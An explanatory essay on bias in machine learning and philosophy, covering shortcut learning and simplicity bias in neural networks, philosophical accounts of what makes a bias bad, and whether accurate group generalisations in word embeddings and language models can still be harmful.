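A preference for simple rules helps if the simplest rule that fits the training data is also correct elsewhere. Otherwise it leads to "shortcut learning", in which a model learns an easy cue that works in its training data and then fails where the cue no longer goes with the right answer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes a standard example, a program that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the program can do well by looking at the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a field.

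Language models also use shortcuts. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, relied on superficial features such as shared vocabulary when judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that relies on shared vocabulary would wrongly conclude from "The nurse was thanked by the lawyer" that "The nurse thanked the lawyer", because all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

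Learning theory does not rule this out, because its usual guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate one such guarantee for a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its examples. If the true rule takes k bits to describe and there are n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on new cases is at most

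(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If the true rule is 100 bits long and the learner sees 10,000 examples, its error rate is below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. This guarantee is a good reason to favour simplicity, but a learner that relies on the background of the photographs can satisfy it as well as one that relies on the birds. If both rules fit all the examples, the learner will choose the background rule when it is shorter.

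More data can sometimes stop a network from relying on the background. Marty and colleagues assume that a network behaves roughly like a program that compresses its training labels, so it favors the rule with the smallest total of bits needed to describe the rule and bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and half a bit per photograph to correct, because some ducks are in fields. A rule about the birds' bodies takes 1,100 bits to describe but only a tenth of a bit per photograph to correct. For 1,000 photographs, the background rule needs fewer bits, 600 against 1,200. For 5,000 photographs, it needs more, 2,600 against 1,600. The totals are equal at 2,500 photographs, and beyond that the body rule's greater accuracy saves more bits than its longer description adds.

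The researchers tested this theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits also had colours that partly predicted the answer. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many separate patterns, which would be useless in a new setting. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Across all the variations the researchers tried, the predicted and actual amounts of data at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

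The same bias therefore made the networks slow to stop relying on colour, which was simple but unreliable, and slow to start relying on the watermarks, which were complicated and unreliable. Collecting more data helped in the first version of the task and hurt in the second. However, the researchers designed these features to be easy to separate. Real photographs contain many overlapping cues, so the switch points would be harder to predict.

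Whether a bias helps also depends on the kind of unfamiliar case. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examined CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. It found that, after further training, models with a stronger simplicity bias performed better on images from a different source, while more complex models better resisted adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause a mistake.

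### Simplicity in language models

Yang and colleagues found both the benefit and the shortcut in language models that solve problems step by step. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and has access to everything it has written. A recursive model works on each part of the problem in a separate workspace that contains only that part, then passes the answer back. For example, to double 2, square the result and add 1, it would do the doubling in a separate workspace.

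The recursive model needed fewer examples to solve new problems like those in training, but the ordinary model caught up as the data increased. When the written solutions were only modestly longer than those in training, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model remained accurate. The ordinary model could represent the correct rule, but it could also fit the training data with a shorter rule that used irrelevant parts of the text. For example, if every training problem ended by adding 0, the final answer would always match the previous result, and a model could learn to copy that result without learning to add. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on complete solutions like those in training and still fail when it has to solve one of the steps on its own.

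The recursive model avoided this because it had no access to the irrelevant text. That restriction is an inductive bias, based on the knowledge that each step can be solved without information from the others. The researchers corrected a harmful bias by adding a better one, which fits Waters and Honenberger's point that the choice of bias matters more than the amount. The same restriction would presumably work poorly for tasks in which a step depends on its context, such as working out who "she" is in the middle of a story.

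Changing the training data can also weaken the preference for simplicity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model can often predict text from a familiar phrase or sentence pattern, which lowers its measured error even if it has not learned the meaning or reasoning behind the text. The researchers used a smaller training run to identify examples that models were slow to learn, then included those examples more often in training. The resulting models had a lower error on text held back from training. So even when the source of the text stays the same, a language model's simplicity bias can be stronger than is best for accuracy.

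A bias toward simple rules may also correct mistakes made by the people or programs that supervise a model. In a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, strong language models learned from labels produced by weaker models and became more accurate than their teachers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that a pretrained model already has some grasp of what the teacher is trying to convey, so the intended rule is simpler for it to learn than that rule plus the teacher's mistakes.

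If this is right, a preference for simplicity should help most when the teacher's mistakes are irregular. If a teacher marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, the errors contain no simple pattern for the model to learn. But a teacher who always prefers the longer answer makes errors that follow a simple rule. If "longer is better" is simpler than the standard the teacher was supposed to apply, the same preference for simplicity would make the model reproduce the teacher's bias.

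Bias and variance can also be measured in the answers of a single finished model. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times each. The variation came from the random choices a model makes while writing and, in some tests, from changes to the examples in the prompt, rather than from training on different samples as in the classical calculation. A model has a bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its wrong answers are scattered. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025. As they reasoned longer, variance made up a larger share of their error. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

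Averaging can reduce this kind of variance without increasing bias. The average of four independent estimates has a quarter of the variance of one, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made the models' errors less erratic. But averaging doesn't reduce the bias. If a model has learned to identify water birds by the water, it will make the same mistake about a duck in a field all 30 times it is asked.

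## What makes a bias bad, according to philosophers?

Some biases are good or bad because of how they affect accuracy. A preference for simple rules helps when the simplest rule is right, but it can also lead a program to identify ducks by the water around them. But people who accuse a judge or an employer of bias usually mean more than that the person makes mistakes. Philosophers disagree about what else is wrong, and about whether the word "bias" already implies a fault.

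### The bias paradox

From the 1980s, feminist critics of science and philosophy showed that men's dominance of many fields had distorted what those fields taught. Many also came to reject impartiality as an ideal, since everyone learns from a particular body, place and social position. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, the philosopher Louise Antony (2022) points out that these criticisms undermine each other, because if nobody can be impartial, it is unclear what is wrong with men being partial. She calls this the "bias paradox".

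The paradox is harder to escape if nobody can learn without bias, as Mitchell argued for machines. Children master the grammar of their language by about the age of four without formal lessons, although the sentences they have heard are compatible with many grammars. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with a mental structure that rules out most of these grammars. A child who relied only on the evidence would never learn to talk. Since good biases are partial too, partiality can't be what makes bad biases bad.

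Antony argues that bad biases are ordinary biases operating in the wrong environment. Her main example is "essentialism", the tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature that explains what they are like. It appears early in childhood, and wording can trigger it. In an experiment by Gelman and Heyman, children who heard that "Rosie is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect others to eat carrots than children who heard that Rosie eats carrots whenever she can. Adults readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, though only a tiny fraction of ticks do. Generalizing this way is sensible when walking in the woods, but Antony sees the same habit behind white Americans' negative attitudes towards Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

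The environment only partly explains this case. The belief that everyone of a certain religion or race shares a hidden nature would be false even in a just society, though it might be rarer or less damaging there. At least some of the fault seems to lie in applying the habit to people at all.

Antony also considers claims that are true, such as that women want to be mothers, which she says polls support. She holds that such claims are true only because injustice has deformed the reality they describe. Someone who uses the claim about motherhood to explain why a university has so few women scientists also implies that the preference is fixed, which draws attention away from the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between a family and a career. In this case the environment gives people an accurate view of what most women want, but it is unjust. Antony's answer therefore relies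 on two standards, truth and justice, and applying the second requires a theory of justice.

Other responses to the paradox rely more on the first standard. *Philosophy of Science*, an essay on analytic feminist approaches, discusses three kinds of feminist empiricism, which accept that all knowledge is partial but treat agreement with observation as the most important test of a theory. By itself, that test can give grounds for objecting to a generalisation about women only if the generalisation is false.

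Antony still keeps a form of objectivity. She proposes that an inquiry is objective to the extent that the inquirers have no stake in the result, which is why tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. Successful predictions can support an assumption that fills a gap in the evidence, but wanting a conclusion to be true does not indicate that it is. Since most inquirers have interests, she recommends making sure that no group with a common interest controls the inquiry.

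### Bias as a response to underdetermination

In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) develops Antony's idea into a general definition, which Johnson calls the functional account. On this account, a bias is whatever systematically leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. More exactly, it is an assumption that is not itself evidence and that reduces the possible conclusions to a manageable number. Johnson's work on values in algorithms also starts from underdetermination.

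Her clearest example is human vision. When two shaded circles are printed side by side, the left one light at the top and dark at the bottom and the right one reversed, most people see a bump on the left and a dent on the right. The retina receives only a flat pattern of light, which at least three scenes could produce: a bump and a dent lit from above, a dent and a bump lit from below, or flat ink on paper. People see the first because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This is a mistake on the printed page, but outdoors, with the sun overhead, the assumption usually leads to the right answer. Johnson imagines deep-sea creatures, lit from cracks in the sea floor, that would do better with the opposite assumption.

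Vision scientists inferred this assumption from experiments because introspection does not reveal it, so a bias need not be a belief that its owner could report. Johnson extends the idea to social bias with the example of Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, rejects her. Ms O sincerely believes in equality but rejects Mary because she seems less suitable, for reasons Ms O could not defend if questioned. MatGPT, a program trained on records of which admitted students had successful careers, also rejects her. Mr T relies on a belief, Ms O on an unconscious association, and MatGPT on similarity to successful past students, most of whom were men. All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so on the functional account they have the same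 bias.

This helps explain why bias is hard to remove. An argument might change Mr T's mind, but Ms O already agrees with it. Johnson suggests that reasoning works best against biases in thought, while repeated exposure to counterexamples works better against biases in perception. One person can have the same bias at both levels and lose it at only one. Changing the mechanism, for instance by altering a program's training data, is usually easier than changing the society whose patterns it has learned, but Johnson expects changes to society to last longer.

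The account may leave out many biases. *In Defense of Bias* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Kelly's reply to his critics, argues that many typical cases of bias do not involve underdetermination. Suppose a referee clearly sees a foul but ignores it because he supports the team that committed it. The evidence was already enough to decide the call, so his loyalty did not make up for missing evidence. Johnson concedes in a note that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, poses a similar problem. She suggests that such biases may have evolved from abilities that do deal with underdetermination, but admits that the problems they evolved to solve are difficult to identify.

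Johnson's account may also count too much as bias, according to Rudolph, Shech and Tamir in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*. A chemist who finds that one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because chemical elements are uniform in this respect. She should not generalize from one sample of wax, because wax can be any of various mixtures. Rudolph and colleagues believe that Johnson's account implies she is biased for treating bismuth and wax differently, which they think would be an odd thing to say.

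A defender of the account can accept the consequence and add that this is a good bias. Another possible reply draws on Waters and Honenberger, who observe that a choice between generalisations may look biased relative to the data alone but unbiased relative to everything else the researcher knows. Either way, the definition does not distinguish good biases from bad ones. Johnson acknowledges this and looks to Kelly's theory for a way to do so.

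### Bias as departure from a norm

According to Kelly's *Bias* (2022), bias typically involves a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". A norm is a standard for how to think or act, such as believing what the evidence supports or treating people with respect. A court makes a mistake if it occasionally convicts an innocent person because a witness lied. It is biased if its wrongful convictions follow a pattern, such as being more common when the innocent person belongs to a particular race.

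On this account, accusations of bias are so often inconclusive because people may disagree about whether someone departed from a norm, whether the departures were systematic, or whether the norm is genuine. The account also offers an explanation of the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. People who judge their own conduct by norms they already accept will mostly find that it conforms, and will find more departures when they apply those norms to someone who accepts different ones.

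Bias also depends on a person's role. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes his example of Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She would be biased if she were the judge, but not if she were a witness who saw the crime. The reviewer adds the case of a mother who can save only one of two drowning children. Saving her own is partial, but it follows a widely accepted norm of parental affection, so it may not be a bias in the critical sense. A lifeguard, by contrast, has a duty to protect all the swimmers impartially.

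Even a bias that violates a genuine norm may be the right choice overall. In another example from the review, terrorists threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes the final. If he obeys, his decisions are biased because they systematically violate the norms of refereeing, but morality and reason require him to obey. On Kelly's account, then, calling a decision biased means that it fails by one standard, which doesn't settle what someone should do when standards conflict.

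Some systematic departures from norms don't seem to be biases. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of people who repeatedly commit a logical fallacy, such as inferring that it has rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. Kelly replies that he is offering an "explication", which refines a concept for theoretical purposes and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answers that calling logical mistakes biased departs seriously from ordinary usage. Psychologists do describe some habitual errors of reasoning as cognitive biases, which supports Kelly on the second example, but nobody describes habitual mispronunciations that way.

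There are also apparent biases that violate no genuine norm. The visual system's assumption about light is one example, because people rely heavily on it to see correctly.

### Is there a harmless sense of "bias"?

Kelly handles these cases with a second, non-pejorative sense of "bias." In this sense, a thing is biased if it violates a standard of symmetry, which roughly requires treating like cases alike, even if nobody has good reason to follow that standard. A bent coin violates the symmetry between heads and tails, but a magician who uses one in a trick does nothing wrong. The visual system is also biased in this sense, because it treats light from above and light from below differently.

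Symmetry is not always worth preserving. Kelly discusses Buridan's ass, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay that starves because it has no reason to prefer either. It would do better with a habit of choosing the left one. Johnson argues that her account and Kelly's agree here, because two identical options are also a case where the facts do not determine the choice.

Kelly adds that biases in the pejorative sense typically involve broken symmetries too, as when a university treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their race. This may be why "girdle" sounds like a plain mistake, since the mispronunciation does not favour anything over a rival. But symmetry is not sufficient for good conduct. A football player once said that his coach treated everyone the same, like dogs, which would make the coach impartial but still wrong to treat his players that way.

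It can also be unclear which cases count as alike. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who penalises the player with the ball whenever a defender steps into his path, although under the rules the foul is the defender's. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so the reviewer considers him incompetent but not biased. That seems right if we should compare the teams. But if we should compare attackers with defenders, the referee favours defenders every time, and a team that relies on running at the basket could reasonably complain of bias.

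Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that Kelly's distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses of "bias" fails for both of its purposes. Kelly uses it to protect his theory from counterexamples and to answer sceptics who doubt that anyone can know there is an external world. He concedes to the sceptics that people are biased against sceptical hypotheses, but maintains that people can still know those hypotheses to be false. Berker suspects that "bias" has no non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias*, resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

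The dispute matters a great deal for Kelly's theory but less for machine learning. Without the second sense, Kelly has to say either that the visual system's assumption is not a bias or that it violates a genuine norm, and neither option is attractive if he wants to explain why scientists call it a bias. Statisticians can define a neutral technical term whether or not ordinary English already has one, and an estimator's bias is the same number either way.

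### Bias as asymmetry in AI

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger apply the symmetry definition to every bias in an AI system, good or bad. They define bias as a violation of a symmetry standard relevant in the context. They prefer this to Danks and London's "deviation from a standard", which would count every crime as a bias, along with every athletic performance that fell short of qualifying for a team.

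The new definition is narrower, but applying it still depends heavily on which symmetries are relevant. The faulty hiring model that adds five points to every score is symmetrical between candidates, because it treats them all alike, but asymmetrical around the true scores, because all its errors are in the same direction. Whether this counts as bias depends on which symmetry someone has a reason to care about.

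Waters and Honenberger argue that when an asymmetry is objectionable, it is so for at least one of three reasons. It may misrepresent something the system is supposed to represent accurately. It may lead to unfair treatment, including an unfair share of attention or an unfair portrayal. Or it may violate a valid ideal for the process itself, such as the rules of logic or a procedure an organisation has adopted.

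An experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had the first two faults. It marked down CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club", so it misjudged women's qualifications and put them at a disadvantage. A hypothetical food charity illustrates the third. The charity has committed to ranking requests by severity of need and then by distance from its warehouse, but requests from some places go straight to the bottom of the list. This breaks the charity's own procedure, whether or not it is also unfair to the people who live there.

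Distinguishing these faults helps people choose a remedy. If a model of shoppers' preferences is less accurate for women because its data about them are unrepresentative, better data may fix both the inaccuracy and the resulting unfairness. More data would not help the charity, whose staff need to follow the procedure.

These categories are mainly useful for deciding what evidence to look for and what kind of argument to make. They do not automatically settle whether a bias is bad, because a system's benefits may outweigh some inaccuracy, and a biased method may reduce the total error, as halving the drug results did. Waters and Honenberger also accept some unfairness, for instance if a system benefits the people it serves worst and no fairer system is feasible. The categories do make it harder for a company to excuse a particular bias that misrepresents or mistreats its users by saying,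 truthfully, that all AI systems have biases and that many are useful.

### What would an unbiased model be?

Developers often call their attempts to remove harmful bias "de-biasing". Rudolph and colleagues object that the term suggests a model can be unbiased regardless of context or norms. They cite a set of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on the images raised the disparity to 68%, so even someone who is happy for a model to reflect its data has a reason to intervene.

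But the developers have to choose which figure to aim for. They could return it to 33% to match the images, adjust it to match who actually cooks, or reduce it to zero so that the model doesn't associate cooking with either sex. Unless these figures coincide, a model that is unbiased by one standard will be biased by the others.

Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation that can underlie a biased judgement. In their example, Bob assumes that his colleague Jan needs help joining a video call because she is elderly. If older people are as good with computers as younger ones, Bob is relying on a false generalisation. The generalisation could instead be true in the United States but not in Europe, from which Jan has recently moved. Bob would then be relying on a truth that does not apply to her.

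A generalisation can also be true and stable. Women are on average shorter than men, but if Bob leaves Jan off a basketball team for that reason, without considering her height or how well she plays, he seems to treat her unfairly. Rudolph and colleagues say that false or unstable generalisations violate norms about knowledge, while relying on a true, stable one can violate a moral norm. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to correct a true, stable generalisation. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that developers should remove every such generalisation from a model.

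Some philosophers suggest treating de-biasing as part of "conceptual engineering", the deliberate revision of concepts. Astronomers did this when they adopted a concept of planet that excludes Pluto. A language model learns which features people typically associate with a word such as "nurse", and developers who change those associations are deciding which ones the word should have. Treating de-biasing this way makes the value judgement explicit, but it doesn't settle which associations developers should choose.

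### Ranking the mathematics applicants

Suppose MatGPT ranks Mary below Mark, whose grades and references are no better, because most of the successful students in its records were men. The ranking may be inaccurate, because women with Mary's record do just as well as men with Mark's but the program's data include too few women for it to learn this. Or it may be accurate, because supervisors neglect women and more women than men leave as a result.

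| Account | If the ranking is inaccurate | If it is accurate because of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Antony | Ordinary learning, misleading records | Ordinary learning, unjust department |
| Functional | A bias, with no verdict on whether it is bad | The same |
| Norm-theoretic | Biased if accuracy is a genuine norm | Biased if another norm forbids the ranking |
| Asymmetry | A bias with a fault of accuracy, and probably of fairness | A bias that may be unfair or break the admissions procedure |
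| Rudolph and colleagues | Relies on a false generalisation | Relies on a true generalisation that better supervision would make false |

The norm-theoretic account could count an inaccurate ranking as biased if accuracy is a genuine norm, but the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that it is. People who once believed that the sun went round the earth were wrong, but they were not biased, because they followed their evidence. On this view, the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, so MatGPT would be unbiased if it drew the best conclusion its records allowed. The criticism would instead apply to the university that relied on those records. Kelly's account allows both answers, depending on which norm is genuine.

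The accounts disagree more about the accurate ranking. Antony would direct the university's attention to its supervisors, because the program has correctly learned the results of their neglect. The functional account puts MatGPT's bias in the same category as Mr T's but does not determine whether either is wrong. Calling the ranking biased in Kelly's pejorative sense requires another norm, such as a duty to judge applicants by their own work.

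Waters and Honenberger would next ask whether the asymmetry is unfair, but fairness can be measured in several ways. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would finish the degree under the present supervisors. A program that predicted this perfectly and admitted only those applicants would treat future graduates alike whatever their sex, but it would admit men at twice the rate of women. To admit 30 of each, the university would have to reject at least ten men who would finish and accept at least ten women who would not, unless the supervision improved. Waters and Honenberger accept that fairness measures often conflict, and advise developers to choose a measure that suits the purpose and to be open about the trade-off.

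Removing sex from the application would not necessarily remove the bias. Johnson describes a fourth evaluator, Dr R, who looks only at test scores and avoids information about gender. If women score lower because of unequal access to test preparation, the functional account can count Dr R's method as biased against women (an instance of what Johnson calls the proxy problem), while a theory based only on what is in the evaluator's mind cannot.

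### Which norms are genuine?

We can ask whether Mr T and Ms O respected Mary because they are people, but it is less clear what respect would require of MatGPT. One could apply the norm to the program's rankings or to the university that decided to use them. The choice affects who has to put things right, and whether a program can be biased in the pejorative sense before anyone acts on its output. Johnson thinks a major task for future research is to work out which moral and epistemic norms apply to artificial systems, to parts of the mind such as vision, and to whole communities.

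The other accounts leave related questions open. Antony's account requires a way to identify unjust environments, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about which biases are bad. Waters and Honenberger say that a process ideal must be "valid and applicable", but their categories do not determine which ideals meet that standard. If the food charity had announced from the start that some districts would always come last, it would be following its procedure, and any objection would depend on whether the procedure was fair.

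Similar disagreements affect the interpretation of experiments. The psychologist Joseph Cesario has criticised studies of bias, arguing that participants who act on a stereotype may not be making an error by the standards of probability theory. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept*, responds that social psychologists might have an ethical reason to call it an error anyway. Two researchers could therefore agree on what the participants decided but disagree about how many of those decisions were mistakes.

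## Can an accurate generalisation about a group still be a harmful bias?

People who act on a stereotype may be estimating probabilities correctly, and so may programs that learn from human writing. The classic evidence is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017).

Caliskan and colleagues examined word embeddings, which are older than today's large language models. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program calculates from the words that tend to appear nearby. Words that occur in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The study used GloVe, a ready-made embedding with 300 numbers per word, built from 840 billion words of web text.

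Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair one concept with another. Reaction times are shorter for pairs that people find similar, such as flowers and pleasant things. The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine. To find out whether a word w is closer to pleasant words or to unpleasant ones, it calculates

s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

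If "rose" had averages of 0.4 and 0.1, its score would be 0.3. If "wasp" had 0.1 and 0.3, its score would be −0.2. The test then compares 25 flowers with 25 insects:

effect size = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all 50 words

The effect size is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the flowers have the same score and all the insects have the same lower score.

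| First set against second set | Closer to | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | career, family words | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts words | male, female words | 1.06 |
| Science, arts words | male, female words | 1.24 |

The embedding reproduced every human association that the researchers tested. Its gender associations also correlated with real statistics. For 50 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer each occupation's name was to female words than to male ones. The correlation between this measure and the percentage of women among American workers in each occupation in 2015 was 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

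Caliskan and colleagues call some of these associations morally neutral (flowers and insects), some problematic (race and gender) and some "simply veridical", or accurate (the distribution of men and women across occupations).

### Is "veridical" the opposite of "problematic"?

Gender appears under both descriptions, which the study's definitions allow. Caliskan and colleagues call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and a true belief can meet that condition. In a 2016 draft, they held that prejudice can be identified only by its consequences, which cannot be found by comparing an association with labour statistics.

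The association between African American names and unpleasant words matches no statistic, and it can do harm. The same draft describes a hypothetical program that judges film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. It would give a review a higher score if the actors had European American names. The association between women and nursing does match a statistic, but it could also do harm if a hospital's recruitment program marked men down because few nurses are men.

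An embedding described as "veridical" can still put occupations in nearly the right order while greatly exaggerating the gaps between them, because doubling every difference would leave a correlation of 0.90 unchanged. *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, 2024) cites a study by Touileb and colleagues in which some later language models treated occupations that are gender-balanced in Norway as male-dominated.

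It is harder to explain what could be wrong with an accurate generalisation about a group than with an inaccurate one, which anyone can object to for its inaccuracy alone. Philosophers have addressed this by looking at where the generalisation comes from, how far people extend it, what harm a mistake would do, and what using it expresses about the group.

### Proxies

Stopping a lender's program from using race often changes little, as Johnson explains in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020). The program looks for whatever best predicts repayment. If race helps predict repayment but the program can no longer use it, the next best predictor is often something that correlates with race, such as a postcode. Johnson calls this the "proxy problem".

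Suppose 20% of borrowers in one group default and 10% in another, wherever they live. The first group makes up four-fifths of the north side of a town and one-fifth of the south side. A program that has only postcodes will learn a default rate of 18% for the north (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%) and 12% for the south (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10%). The gap between the groups' average predicted rates is smaller than the gap between their actual rates, but it remains. The program also overestimates the default risk of the second group's members in the north, at 18% instead of 10%.

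The lender could remove postcodes as well, but its predictions would be less accurate. Johnson argues that this trade-off is common, because the best available predictors in a society shaped by oppression are often proxies for belonging to an oppressed group. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

Using a proxy can seem innocent, as when the evaluator Dr R looks only at test scores. Johnson argues that his method may still be biased against women if they score lower because of unequal access to test preparation.

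His method may also be inaccurate, depending on what the preparation teaches. If it teaches only exam technique, a woman who scores 60 may know as much mathematics as a man who scores 70, and Dr R underestimates her. But if it teaches mathematics that the course requires, the scores correctly predict who is ready, and Dr R passes on an earlier injustice without misjudging the applicants.

A defender of Dr R can reply that almost all reasoning uses proxies. Johnson agrees, and gives the example of a program that uses the pixels of a photograph as a proxy for a shape and the shape as a proxy for a dog. It is also unclear which features count as proxies for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, mentions postcode, income and earlier arrests as candidates, and calls the definition "far from obvious". But income is plainly relevant to whether a person can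 repay a loan.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban every feature that correlates with race or sex. It does not answer Johnson's point about Dr R, which concerns the reason for the correlation. But even if an injustice explains the women's scores, ignoring the scores and admitting the women to a course they are unprepared for might not help them. The university might do better to keep the test and teach the missing mathematics.

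### How far does a statistic extend?

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, locates the fault in what people assume about an accurate statistic. Anyone who believes a statistic also assumes, usually without saying so, that it would hold under certain conditions. This assumption determines which new cases they apply the statistic to, or "project" it to, and it may be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

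Suppose 20% of the students in a physics department are women. One lecturer thinks this is because of how the department recruits, and another thinks that few women have any talent for physics. Both believe the same true statistic. But if the department starts recruiting differently, the second lecturer will still expect 20%, and may advise a gifted female applicant to study something else. On Munton's account, the second lecturer's belief was flawed before it led to any false prediction.

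Beliefs about things other than social groups can have the same flaw. For example, a walker who knows that most of the mushrooms in one wood are edible makes the same kind of mistake by eating freely in the next wood on that basis. Munton thinks the flaw still explains why statistics about social groups cause particular concern.

Embeddings make the mistake easy because they can omit context. GloVe, for example, has one vector for each word and doesn't record the period or country to which an association applies. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that their correlation for names may have been weaker than the one for occupations because the census figures dated from 1990. A name's popularity among boys and girls changes over time, so a generalisation that was accurate in 1990 may fail for children born later.

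Munton's argument doesn't cover generalisations that hold as widely as people think they do. Bob left Jan off the basketball team because women are on average shorter than men, and he need not have misjudged how widely that statistic holds. If he treated her unfairly, something else must explain why. Munton's distinction therefore explains many cases in which an accurate statistic misleads people, but not why it might be wrong to rely on one that doesn't mislead them.

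### Does a belief need more evidence if a mistake would wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu describes a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator that someone is a member of staff. It seems wrong to assume from skin colour alone that a particular person works there. But Basu says, in a passage quoted in *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022), that ignoring the evidence would risk inaccurate beliefs. Some philosophers have concluded that this conflict between morality and evidence has no solution.

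Defenders of "moral encroachment", including Basu, deny that the evidence is sufficient. Marley (2023), in *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, summarises their idea as the claim that a belief requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. This resembles the argument about inductive risk and the self-driving car, but goes further by making the stakes relevant to whether a belief is justified, not only to what someone should do.

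Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jorgensen, starts from cases where the evidence makes a claim very probable, yet it seems one shouldn't believe it. To explain them, she proposes that accepting a claim requires enough evidence to rule out the alternatives, and that how much is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Inferences from demographic statistics also repeatedly expose the same people to mistakes.

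Suppose that of 100 Black people at a club one evening, 90 are staff and 10 are guests. A member who assumes that any Black person there is staff will be right 90% of the time. But if 20 members make this assumption and each meets every guest, each of the 10 Black guests will face the mistake 20 times, and no white guest will face it.

Critics can reply that the stakes change what the members should do, not what the evidence supports. A member may think it 90% probable that a stranger works at the club and still ask before handing over a coat. Richard Jeffrey defended the value-free ideal in a similar way. Bolinger's account concerns accepting a claim outright, so it does not show that anything is wrong with the member's 90% confidence.

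This disagreement matters less for a program. A translation program that has to choose "he" or "she" gives one answer, whatever probability it has calculated. Its developers can decide how probable an answer must be before the program uses it, without settling whether a person would be justified in believing it. In the club, if offending a guest is 19 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, a program should assume that someone is staff only when the probability is above 95%, so at 90% it should ask.

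### Can an accurate generalisation be demeaning?

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when and because it is demeaning. To demean people is to treat them as having a lower status while having enough power to lower it. Discrimination can be demeaning even if the discriminator does not intend it and nobody's status falls. Charging young drivers more for insurance discriminates by age, but it does not express the view that young people matter less.

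Yun and colleagues apply this account to language models. Their main example is a 2021 study by Lucy and Bamman, who had GPT-3, an early large language model, write stories from sentences about characters in 402 works of contemporary English fiction. The stories associated female characters with family, emotions and parts of the body, and male characters with politics, war, sport and crime. They also described women more often by their appearance and men more often in terms of power. Yun and colleagues argue that these patterns give women a lower status, and that language models have the necessary power because so many organisations now use them.

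If they are right, being accurate does not excuse a generalisation. GPT-3 may have described women much as published fiction does, but in that case the fiction was demeaning too. Hellman's account also applies easily to a program, because it depends on what an act means, not on what anyone was thinking.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends the rival view that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off. This gives researchers something to measure, whereas people may disagree about what a text expresses. For example, a sentence saying that women do most of the housework could be a sneer or a complaint. Yun and colleagues object that the link between a measured bias and later harm is often vague, and that researchers who focus on harm can overlook discrimination whose effects are hard to see. But their test of power is whether a model can turn discriminatory bias into "real harm", so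 their own account depends partly on consequences.

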